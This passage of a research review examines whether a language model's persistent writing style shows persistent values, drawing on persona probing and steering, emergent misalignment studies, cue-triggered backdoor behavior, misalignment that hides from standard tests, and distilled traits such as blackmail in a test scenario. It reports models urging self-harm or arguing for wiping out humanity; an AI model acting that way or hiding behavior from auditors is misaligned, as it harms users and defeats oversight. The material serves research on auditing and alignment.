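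The slacker seems to have kept some of the Assistant's dislikes. His prompt mentions only a dislike of effort, but among the tasks with the most reliable estimates, his three least favorite were all requests for help with wrongdoing, such as exploiting data breaches. The Assistant's three least favorite were of the same kind. The slacker may also have expected these requests to take a lot of work. The mathematician's three least favorite tasks were all fiction, including a story about a dog and a cat who become friends.

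Gilg and colleagues then looked for the internal basis of these preferences. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the network's activations x after it has read the task:

μ̂ = w · x + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match the utilities as closely as possible. The weights w also define a direction in activation space. The researchers trained this probe only on the Assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the Assistant's actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

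Next they applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while it played Kross. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with Kross's utilities at about −0.15, as the Assistant's own utilities did. The correlation was +0.24, so the probe had learned something about the Assistant that also helped predict Kross's choices.

In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemma replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. The probe's average score for harmful replies was 4.52 points lower than for harmless ones when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it was Kross. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding network, which mainly represents what a text is about, gave the harmful replies lower scores in both cases.

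The same direction could also control Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. Averaged over the six characters, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% with strong steering against it to about 95% with equally strong steering toward it. With enough steering toward a harmless task, even Kross chose it. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction made Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, but it had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

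The direction appears to represent something closer to what the current character wants, which depends on the persona, than to goodness. If it simply represented goodness, adding it should have made Kross kinder. A shared mechanism would support the inference from style to values only if dispositions stayed the same as long as the mechanism did, but in Gemma the same direction predicts and steers the choices of characters who want different things. An auditor who found the direction would know where to look for each persona's preferences but would still have to check what they are.

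Kross's preferences are mostly unrelated to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15, rather than completely reversed. They reverse on harmful requests, and the main collection of such requests supplied only about a tenth of the probe's training tasks. The evidence that the two personas share the same internal representation of preferences is also limited, since the probe accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls this representation "largely shared across personas", but the later full version claims only that some information transfers.

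The results for Qwen support the more cautious claim. Steering with the probe's direction had no comparable effect on its choices. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, putting the character in the weights rather than the prompt. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05. In a smaller Llama model, however, probes transferred to fine-tuned characters, so changing the weights doesn't always separate a character's preferences from the Assistant's.

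The experiment also offers some evidence on whether a single agent with its own goals plays all the characters. If so, probes trained on different characters might all make errors skewed toward that agent's preferences. Each probe's errors were skewed mainly toward the preferences of the character it was trained on. The errors this didn't explain matched the mathematician's utilities slightly better than the Assistant's. A hidden agent could still have preferences that a linear probe or these tasks don't reveal.

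### Answers that change with the order of the questions

Before attributing a change in answers to the persona, researchers need to know how much the answers change without one. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a test framework called PERSIST. They collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models, mostly to questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits and on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. In one experiment, each model answered the same questions in 250 different orders, with nearly all the randomness removed from its choice of words.

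Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Having a model reason step by step before answering usually made its answers vary more. Questionnaires rewritten to suit language models, for example by replacing a statement about being depressed with one about focusing on negative aspects, produced about as much variation as the originals.

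This is a problem for any study that gives each persona a questionnaire only once. If the judge's score for one question has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, a difference of 0.2 between the judge and the pirate could easily be chance. Averaging over 250 independent runs reduces the standard error to 0.3/√250, or about 0.02. A model can therefore have stable average traits even though its individual answers vary.

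Tosato and colleagues conclude more broadly that current models may lack what they would need to behave in a truly consistent way. The questionnaires alone can't establish that, since they measure how models describe themselves. But average scores also don't rule out a single bad answer, which can do serious harm in uses such as medical advice.

The averages changed clearly with the persona. Two personas based on psychiatric criteria for antisocial personality and schizophrenia scored higher than the Assistant on undesirable traits and lower on desirable ones. A teacher and a Buddhist monk scored lower than the Assistant on undesirable traits. The monk also gave more consistent answers than the Assistant, while the schizophrenia persona gave less consistent ones, perhaps partly because the models were portraying inconsistency as part of that character.

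### Questionnaires and everyday replies

People's questionnaire answers usually give some indication of how they behave. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with how likely the models were to write certain replies to real questions, which ranged from general requests to personal dilemmas, such as whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

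Each of the 104 questions came with five prepared replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also completed questionnaires about themselves. From these ratings, researchers could link replies to values such as security or kindness. Song and colleagues scored a model on each value c with

score(c) = meanₛ meanᵣ log P(r | s).

P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r to question s. For each question, the formula averages the log probabilities of the replies linked to the value, then averages the results over the questions. A model that tends to favor kind replies should have a relatively high score for kindness.

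Rankings of the same values from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74, but rankings from everyday replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3. For personality traits, the correlations between everyday replies and questionnaires were 0.26 and 0.11, depending on the questionnaire. People's questionnaire answers did predict which of the prepared replies they would identify with, so the replies had some connection to what the questionnaires measure.

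One reason for the mismatch may be that models can tell what a questionnaire measures. When Song and colleagues asked models which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, their average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the everyday replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. After the rewriting, the trait that an item measured explained 24% of the variation in scores on the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

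A similar effect might explain some of the stability that Lee and colleagues found. A statement about hurting a defenseless animal is plainly a moral test, and a model may give the approved answer for almost any character. Song and colleagues didn't study that questionnaire, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by rewriting the items about harm and giving them to the same 200 random people.

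Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models simple demographic personas and compared the resulting changes in values with differences between real groups in a European survey. In the table, 1 means a model's values changed in the same direction as the human differences, 0 means the two were unrelated, and −1 means they went in opposite directions.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Everyday replies |
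|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

A right-wing persona gave recognizably right-wing answers to the questionnaire, but its everyday replies tended to change in the opposite direction. Relative to the spread of a model's scores across the ten values, the questionnaire changes were over three times as large as the differences between human groups. The changes in everyday replies were about half as large as those on the questionnaire, but still larger than the human differences. So the personas did affect the models' likely replies, and the lack of human-like changes doesn't mean that the models' values stayed the same.

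Lee and colleagues report that personas barely change a model's questionnaire answers, while Song and colleagues report that the effect is too large, but the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues focused mainly on harm and fairness, on which ordinary people tend to agree. Song and colleagues measured changes across ten values, including tradition and power, and compared them with the small differences between real groups. Neither study tested what a model does when given a persona that wants to hurt someone.

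### Characters that the network portrays badly

Personas may also seem to share values because the network fails to make them different, which is often called persona collapse. Similarly, an actor who played a saint and a murderer in the same way would make them seem equally kind, but this would show the audience his limited range and little about his values. The self-introductions in *The Chameleon's Limit* suggest that some models are much more prone to persona collapse than others.

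Questions without moral content can help distinguish persona collapse from persistent values. Suppose a model plays 100 villains and 100 nurses, and 95% of each group refuse to explain a poison. If the villains and nurses also give the same answers about their work, their homes and their favorite films, the model is probably portraying them badly. If they differ on everything except the poison, the refusal is more likely to reflect a disposition that persists across characters. Comparing these answers with human ones would also show whether real people in those roles differ.

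The models in these studies didn't portray all their characters alike. Lee and colleagues found that a person's religion greatly changed the answers on tradition, although sex made almost no difference on any value. They caution that the models may have been reproducing stereotypes about religious people. Gemma's mathematician, slacker and contrarian chose very different tasks, so persona collapse can't explain what they still had in common. But the prompts for these three characters described their preferences in detail, while a prompt that gives only an age or a level of education leaves the model to infer the character's preferences.

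Some older models could hardly maintain a character. Kovač and colleagues found no stable ranking of values in the chat versions of LLaMA-2, whether they put the persona in the system prompt or in the user's message. If a model's characters don't keep their values from one conversation to the next, similar values across characters could simply mean that the model portrays them weakly.

The reason a villain is harmless also affects whether he will stay harmless as models improve. If the network is only playing him badly, a network that is better at acting could make him dangerous, whereas a shared aversion to harm could survive that improvement. A test on today's model may give the same result in both cases, so an auditor who sees harmless villains should check how convincing they are in other respects.

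### Which dispositions persist

The results differ by disposition, persona and measure. The last row of the table refers back to Lu and colleagues' experiment on personas likely to go along with harmful requests.

| Disposition | Personas | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about harm and fairness | Random ordinary people | Questionnaire (Lee and colleagues) | Mostly stable |
| Attachment to tradition | People of different religions | Questionnaire (Lee and colleagues) | Changes strongly |
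| Undesirable personality traits | Teacher, monk and two clinical personas | Questionnaire (Tosato and colleagues) | Lower or higher than the Assistant's, as the persona suggests |
| Value priorities | People of different ages, sexes, politics and education | Likelihood of prepared replies (Song and colleagues) | Change, but unlike human groups |
| Preference for harmless tasks | A user with no stated wish | Predicted coin toss (Marks and colleagues) | Persists in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
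| Preferences among tasks | Six vivid characters | Choices between tasks (Gilg and colleagues) | Correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15 to 0.45 |
| Avoidance of harmful replies | Characters likely to comply with harmful requests | Written replies (Lu and colleagues) | Mostly lost |

Concern about harm persisted best when the persona, like the random farm manager or the user who tosses a coin, had no wish to hurt anyone. When a prompt described a character who enjoys cruelty, Gemma's preference between harmful and harmless tasks reversed. Lu and colleagues' personas also made normally cautious models give harmful replies most of the time. Persona leakage may well be real, but in these open models a few sentences of description could usually overcome it.

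The refusal to continue the anthrax document may be harder to overcome, but that test had no villain. To find out, researchers would need to have the same model play a convincing villain, give it requests that range from mild cruelty to mass killing, and record at what point, if any, the villain starts to refuse. If the villain insults people freely but never explains how to make anthrax, the model's refusal to help with mass killing has persisted but its reluctance to insult people hasn't. The villain's style might identify the model in every reply without showing where the refusals start.

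## When behavior flips and style may stay the same

A network whose behavior reversed while its style stayed the same would be a counterexample to the inference from style to values. Several published experiments measured behavior but not style, so although they look like counterexamples, they don't show that style stayed the same.

A real counterexample requires two sets of texts from the same network, with researchers measuring style and behavior in both. The stylistic features they chose beforehand must stay within a stated margin, the δ of the earlier definition. In some situation, the network must also switch from mostly doing one thing to mostly doing the opposite. A smaller change may already exceed an auditor's margin for dispositions, but a reversal avoids disputes about where to set that margin.

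The inference concerns texts from the same network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model before and after fine-tuning is strictly speaking two networks. Comparing them tests whether style and dispositions stay together through further training, which bears on premise 4. Comparing one network's texts with and without a persona prompt or some other cue tests the inference directly.

Measuring the style wouldn't take much extra work. Suppose a network uses a construction 8 times per 1,000 words in both conditions, and researchers want to show that the two rates differ by less than 1 use per 1,000 words. If the uses were independent, they would need about 137,000 words from each condition for an 80% chance of showing this, or about 460 answers of 300 words each. Studies of harmful behavior often collect more than that, so researchers could sometimes make the missing measurement with texts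 that already exist.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

The best-known sudden change in behavior is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for wiping out humanity. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues' matched control models did not show the effect.

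In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with advice instead of code. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 examples from medicine, law or security. Each dataset came in two versions, one with subtly harmful advice and one with sound advice. Each fine-tuned model then answered each of Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions 30 times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

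| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Sound advice, highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

The models trained on sound advice gave at most 1 misaligned answer in 240. The effect therefore comes from the harmful content, or something that regularly came with it, rather than from fine-tuning itself or the subject of the advice.

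A rise from almost nothing to 35% is too large for the disposition to count as unchanged. But it isn't a reversal, because even the worst model gave other answers about two thirds of the time. Some dispositions also seem to survive. Rao and colleagues saw no strong change when they gave an emergently misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly consists of harmful answers to innocent questions, so an auditor who tested only refusals could miss it.

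Neither study reports measuring style, so neither provides a counterexample, but both contain hints that the text changed in form as well as content. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, between 4% and 18% of the answers from models trained on harmful advice were incoherent, compared with 1% to 8% after sound advice. The instructions that Rao and colleagues gave their judge include a special label for Python code unrelated to the question, because such models sometimes produce it, and a classifier would detect that change in form.

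### Whose fingerprint a fine-tuned model has

A fine-tuned model can have a stylistic fingerprint that distinguishes it from its parent and still resemble its parent in style. Emergent misalignment could therefore be a counterexample to the inference from persistent style to persistent values. It would be a poor one if fine-tuning gave the model a completely new fingerprint, since style and conduct would then change together.

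The classifier experiments of Modarres and colleagues included a test of such small differences. They used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small update ΔW to add to them. The strength of the update can then be varied:

W = W₀ + α · ΔW.

The researchers fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on math problems, then set α to values from 0.05 to 1. The larger α was, the more easily a classifier could distinguish the adapted model's text from the original's. Versions with neighboring values of α were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier mostly did little better than guessing. So even training on math changes how a model writes, and the change increases gradually with α.

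This classifier had to choose between parent and child. Testing whether the child would still be taken for its parent would require adding other model families as candidates. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. Its system learns what each family's text is like and picks the family under which a given text is most probable. It named the right source for 74% of texts even when both the kind of text and the model version were new to it. A new version usually differs from its predecessor much more than a lightly fine-tuned model differs from its parent, so the family resemblance probably survives most light fine-tuning.

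How much of a model's style survives must depend on the training examples. Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after Sun and colleagues trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, so training on enough of another writer's prose can hide a model's origin. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of models can also wrongly suggest that two models are related. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, their classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT.

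*Stemma* (2026) warns that signals in open-ended text may shift when someone adapts a model, so people who trace model ownership have reason to distrust ordinary prose. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing fingerprints are often fragile under fine-tuning. Its method searches for rare prompts to which a model and its fine-tuned descendants respond alike. Those responses can establish a model's ancestry, but they aren't a writing style, and a reader wouldn't see them in ordinary conversation.

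Vetter and colleagues' models would be well suited to a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated both the harmful and the sound datasets, so each harmful model has a harmless counterpart with the same parent and the same teacher, trained on the same subject. If parent and teacher determine most of a model's style, a classifier should often confuse the two models, even though one gives harmful answers up to 35% of the time and the other hardly ever does. That result would be strong evidence that training can change conduct without changing style much. It wouldn't meet the full standard, because the two models have different weights.

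There is less reason to expect a new prose style from fine-tuning on insecure code, because the training answers are code and contain few sentences to imitate. The parent model's prose habits might survive almost intact when the fine-tuned model writes in English. This prediction would be easy to check by giving the same neutral questions to the parent, the fine-tuned model and a matched control.

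### The dispute over what changes

Whether we should expect style to change along with behavior depends partly on what the fine-tuning does to the network, and researchers disagree about that.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the network acquires a character, a general tendency that shapes its answers on every subject. They had GPT-5 play an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant and answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers that were merely wrong.

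The models trained on evil answers became clearly misaligned, including on subjects outside their training, while those trained on wrong answers showed almost no misalignment. Scores on a standard knowledge test held steady for the models trained on evil answers but fell for the others. Su and colleagues conclude that corrupted knowledge can't explain the harmful behavior. However, they counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so an answer with dangerous medical advice might not count.

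If this account is right, a change of character probably changes the style as well. GPT-5 wrote the training answers under instructions to show open malice, so the models could copy a villain's tone as well as his aims. Su and colleagues scored how strongly the answers expressed each trait, but a score for evil doesn't separate what a villain recommends from how he phrases it, and they report no measure of style that would separate the two.

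Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine their models and found changes related to both behavior and style. A harmful model showed more activity than its harmless counterpart in features for manipulation, role-play and sarcasm, and less in features for refusal, empathetic language and the identity of an assistant. Sarcasm and empathetic language are partly matters of style. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment, and many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. These are changes in internal activity on test questions, so they suggest that the writing changed but don't establish it.

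Adding a single feature to the harmless models could also produce the behavior. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature associated with requests for an "evil" assistant raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62% and gave the answers a cynical voice. Of the three strongest features in Gemma 2, one produced grandiose claims to power, another rigid rules about the sexes, and the third calls for mass mobilization. Randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. A reader could presumably tell these voices apart, so at least this way of making a model harmful seems to affect its style.

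Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the network has become a different character. They think the training generalizes to questions that resemble the training data and fades with distance. To test this, they recorded the original model's activations x for each test question and compared them with the average activations μ for the training data:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ).

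They sorted the questions by distance from the training data, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and compared each bin's distance with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were on average. Answers tended to be less evil the further the questions were from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets.

They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with making an unmodified model act evil, either through an instruction in the system prompt or through eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil on about 2,000 questions from real chats.

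| How the model became evil | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Instruction | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The average correlations support this, but the persona prompt's average is nearly zero because it combines models that behaved in opposite ways. In Olmo, the prompt produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning, so this test couldn't distinguish the two in that model. Averaging answers within bins also makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for single questions. The evidence shows that persona prompts and fine-tuning often spread their effects differently,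 but not that fine-tuning never creates a character.

A second set of results is harder to reconcile with one evil character behind every case. For each of several datasets, the researchers extracted the direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from others. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the direction for bad medical advice was unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure code direction raised it to 15.3%.

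The form of the training examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content. The rate of misaligned answers was about half as high, on average, when the examples were code. A stylistic property of the training data therefore affected how far a disposition spread, which could give a defender of the common-source premise some encouragement. But the experiment doesn't show that a model in which the disposition spreads further also writes differently.

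Rao and colleagues found that answer length, another surface property, also matters. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behavior, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

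An apparent change in a model's resistance to bad training thus came largely from the length of the training answers. Rao and colleagues didn't measure the length of the model's own answers, so their result concerns only style in the training data. They also worked mainly with one model and one dataset. Still, anyone who compares harmful and harmless twins should first match the length of the training answers, or the classifier may separate the twins by length alone.

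All of these studies treat misalignment largely as one quantity, which Domingues and colleagues consider a mistake. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. If the rate of a behavior was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they recorded the shift

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, is half of the possible worsening, so Δ is 0.5. Sound advice on the same prompts produced shifts near zero.

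Fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misbehavior on the eight original questions often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates, the biggest difference on a single behavior was typically 0.28, and in 68% of pairs at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences might not recur. Anyone who claims that behavior flipped while style stayed the same therefore has to specify which behavior.

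One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed its behavior, with an average shift of 0.001, even though the fine-tuning update was active during the test. If a classifier could distinguish this model's text from its parent's, that would be the opposite dissociation, in which style changes and behavior doesn't. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning method had little effect on the model's unusual architecture. If so, its style may not have changed either, but they didn't measure it.

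### Behavior that appears only with a cue

In the fine-tuning experiments, the well-behaved model and the harmful one have different weights. Conditional behavior, such as a backdoor, avoids this problem because the same weights produce both kinds of behavior and only the cue in the prompt changes.

Su and colleagues built such networks. For each of three bad characters, they used 1,000 training examples. Half had a cue in the prompt and an answer that showed the bad character. The other half had the same questions without the cue, with good answers. After training, the networks' answers stayed close to normal when the cue was absent. When it was present, the trained trait rose sharply while the other two stayed low. This held for all three characters and both models they tested.

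This comes closer to the standard than emergent misalignment does. The researchers measured the same network's behavior under both conditions and found a large change, but they didn't compare the style of the two sets of answers. The styles might well have differed, because the training answers for the cue had the tone of a villain or a flatterer. A better candidate would be a network trained on harmful answers written in the same even, polite prose as the harmless ones.

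Small changes in a prompt can matter even when nobody has planted a cue. Li and colleagues took emergently misaligned models and added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, leaving its meaning largely unchanged. They averaged 30 answers for each of 200 versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average spread in how evil the answers were ranged from 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Some of that spread must be chance, given only 30 answers per version. But here too, the same weights produced very different answers to nearly the same question. Li and colleagues don't report whether the answers also differed in style.

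Conditional behavior limits the inference even if style does change when the cue appears. Ordinary text comes from conversations without the cue. Let H be the hypothesis that a network has a hidden conditional behavior and t a sample of its ordinary text. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(H | t) / Pr(not H | t) = [Pr(t | H) / Pr(t | not H)] · [Pr(H) / Pr(not H)].

Suppose that when the cue is absent, the network writes exactly as it would have without the hidden behavior. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and text written without the cue is no evidence either way. An auditor who thought the risk was 1 in 100 should still think so after reading a million words of such text, although a few paragraphs may have been enough to identify the network.

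In practice, a network with a planted behavior might write slightly differently even without the cue, since the LoRA experiment suggests that any fine-tuning leaves some trace. The auditor could tell from the trace that someone had fine-tuned the network. But harmless fine-tuning leaves traces too, so to tell the two apart, the auditor would need texts from many networks with planted behaviors and many with harmless fine-tuning.

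Behavior can also flip in models without a deliberate backdoor. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. Someone who reads only ordinary text might be unable to tell such a model from a properly repaired one by its style or conduct.

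### The reply that a finer classifier would notice

A defender of the inference can answer that a classifier trained to name models is too crude for this purpose, because it learns only the features that separate Llama from Qwen. A classifier trained to separate a network's harmful answers from its harmless ones might detect a stylistic change each time the behavior flips, which would mean that style and values change together.

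The reply may be right about many cases. A finer classifier could pick up the increase in sarcasm and the loss of empathetic language in Vetter and colleagues' models. If every published flip came with a change in style, none would count as a counterexample as long as the chosen features included the one that changed.

But the reply undermines the argument it was meant to defend. Suppose a network uses a characteristic construction 8 times per 1,000 words whether or not it is giving harmful answers, while its sarcastic remarks rise from 1 to 6 per 1,000 words when it is. The construction identifies the network, but it persisted when the behavior changed, so its persistence was no evidence that the behavior would persist. The sarcasm does track the behavior, but it didn't persist, so the argument can't start from it.

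The finer classifier also needs examples of both kinds of behavior before it can learn the difference. Someone has to find or provoke the harmful behavior first, so the auditor still has to test for it. If the behavior is conditional, the classifier has nothing to detect until the cue appears.

Another risk is that the classifier responds to content instead of style. If it labels an answer harmful because the answer recommends violence, it is detecting the conduct itself, and the result is not evidence of a difference in style. To rule this out, researchers could train it only on answers in which both versions of a network behave well, such as recipes or news summaries.

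That version of the test could produce evidence in the defender's favor. Researchers could take the harmful and harmless twins of three of Vetter and colleagues' parent models, match their training answers for length, train a classifier on the twins' harmless texts, and then test it on the twins of the fourth parent. If the classifier could pick out the harmful twin from harmless texts such as recipes, style would carry information about conduct that the content doesn't show. An auditor could use style as a warning sign in an unfamiliar model, though only for the kinds of harmful training the classifier had learned from.

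## What imitation and distillation show about separating style from traits

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to give a cheaper model some of the abilities of a more expensive one, but it also shows which of a teacher's properties students acquire together. If students always acquired both style and dispositions from a teacher's answers, the two would have a common source, at least in the sense that both came from the same examples. A student that acquires only one shows that training can separate them.

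The student usually learns to reproduce the teacher's text token by token. In a richer version, it learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Both methods change the student's weights, so these experiments test what a model learns from training examples. They don't directly test how one network behaves under different persona prompts.

### Answers that pass on an identity

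In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial models and from people. Zhong removed examples that named a model or developer, then fine-tuned open models, each on one set of answers. Zhong then asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, such as who made it, repeating each question eight times.

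Many students called themselves by the teacher's name. The base version of OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after training on the human answers and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised how often it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%, but answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

Zhong thinks the students learned to connect Claude's writing style with its name during pre-training, since recent web text includes many chatbot answers alongside the chatbots' names. This explanation fits the persona selection model, in which answers in Claude's style would be evidence that the Assistant is Claude. The effect was larger in networks with more recent training data, and students mostly named older, more widely discussed models from the teacher's family rather than the teacher.

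To test how much of the identity transfer depended on style, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in unformatted "caveman" language, such as "Brazil have many cities." Nearly all of the transfer disappeared in two of the three student models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 percentage points to 28. For the first two, the Claude identity depended on text that read like Claude's, and the inference from style to values relies on this kind of link between style and character. But because a different model wrote the new text, the rewriting could also have removed subtler traces of Claude that a reader wouldn't call style.

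The link didn't extend to the one set of opinions that Zhong tested. A large Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But when the Claude-trained model answered 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each, it still took the Chinese government's side far more often than Claude did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 hedged all five times. The model often adopted Claude's name, then, without adopting its views on these subjects. This was a preliminary test of one model with a single training run, and Qwen's own post-training may have fixed its answers on China too firmly for training on everyday questions to change them.

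### Teachers that imitate one another

In Zhong's data, each answer was in the style of the model that wrote it. A follow-up experiment in August 2026 separated style from writer by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 1,000 questions while imitating each of the other two. One version of the prompt named the model to imitate, and the other gave three sample answers without naming the model that wrote them. With six pairs of writer and imitated model, two kinds of prompt and three student models, there were 36 training runs.

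The researchers trained a classifier on the three teachers' ordinary answers, and it identified the teacher for 82.1% of held-out answers. They used its scores to measure how far a text had moved toward the imitated model. The first three rows of the table use the producer's ordinary answers, or a student trained on them, as the baseline.

| Measure | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|
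| Teachers' writing, toward the imitated model | +13.71 |
| Students' writing, toward the imitated model | +10.64 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.28 (95% interval −1.62 to 2.18) |
| Students' claims to be the producer, compared with training on human answers | +17.7 |

The students learned to write more like the imitated model but were no more likely to say they were that model. Sample answers moved the teachers' writing much further than a name did (21.22 points against 6.21), which fits Tian's finding that models pick up style from text in their context. The stronger imitation still didn't lead to more claims to be the imitated model. In the clearest case, Gemini imitated GPT, and the researchers trained each student three times with different random seeds. The students' writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT, while their claims to be GPT changed by −2.46 points, with an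 interval that includes zero.

The imitations were incomplete, so one can still defend the link between style and identity. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still scored the producer highest of the three teachers. If a student takes the name of whichever model its training text resembles most, a partial shift in style would leave the name unchanged, and the results would agree with Zhong's. A better test would need imitations that the classifier mostly attributed to the imitated model.

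DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception. When it learned from Gemini's imitation of Claude, the balance of its claims moved from Gemini toward Claude by 28.4 points with the named prompt and 15.9 with the samples. But the samples moved its writing further toward Claude than the named prompt did, so its claims didn't simply follow the measured style.

Apart from the repeated case, most of the results come from a single seed. The 17.7-point figure also probably overstates what the producers passed on, because training on human answers made GPT-OSS and DeepSeek much less likely to state their original identity, which lowered the baseline. The experiment shows that a recognizable style and another inherited property can be separated. But identity claims aren't values, and the experiment didn't test whether the students behaved more like the producer or the imitated model.

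### Conduct that passes between model families

Other distillation experiments measured behavior. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits of Gemini models: blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, doubting that the year is really 2026, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps calling their answers wrong. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely went away when the researchers used the original answers from the Olmo project's training data, which two other models had written. Negative emotion depended little on the teacher.

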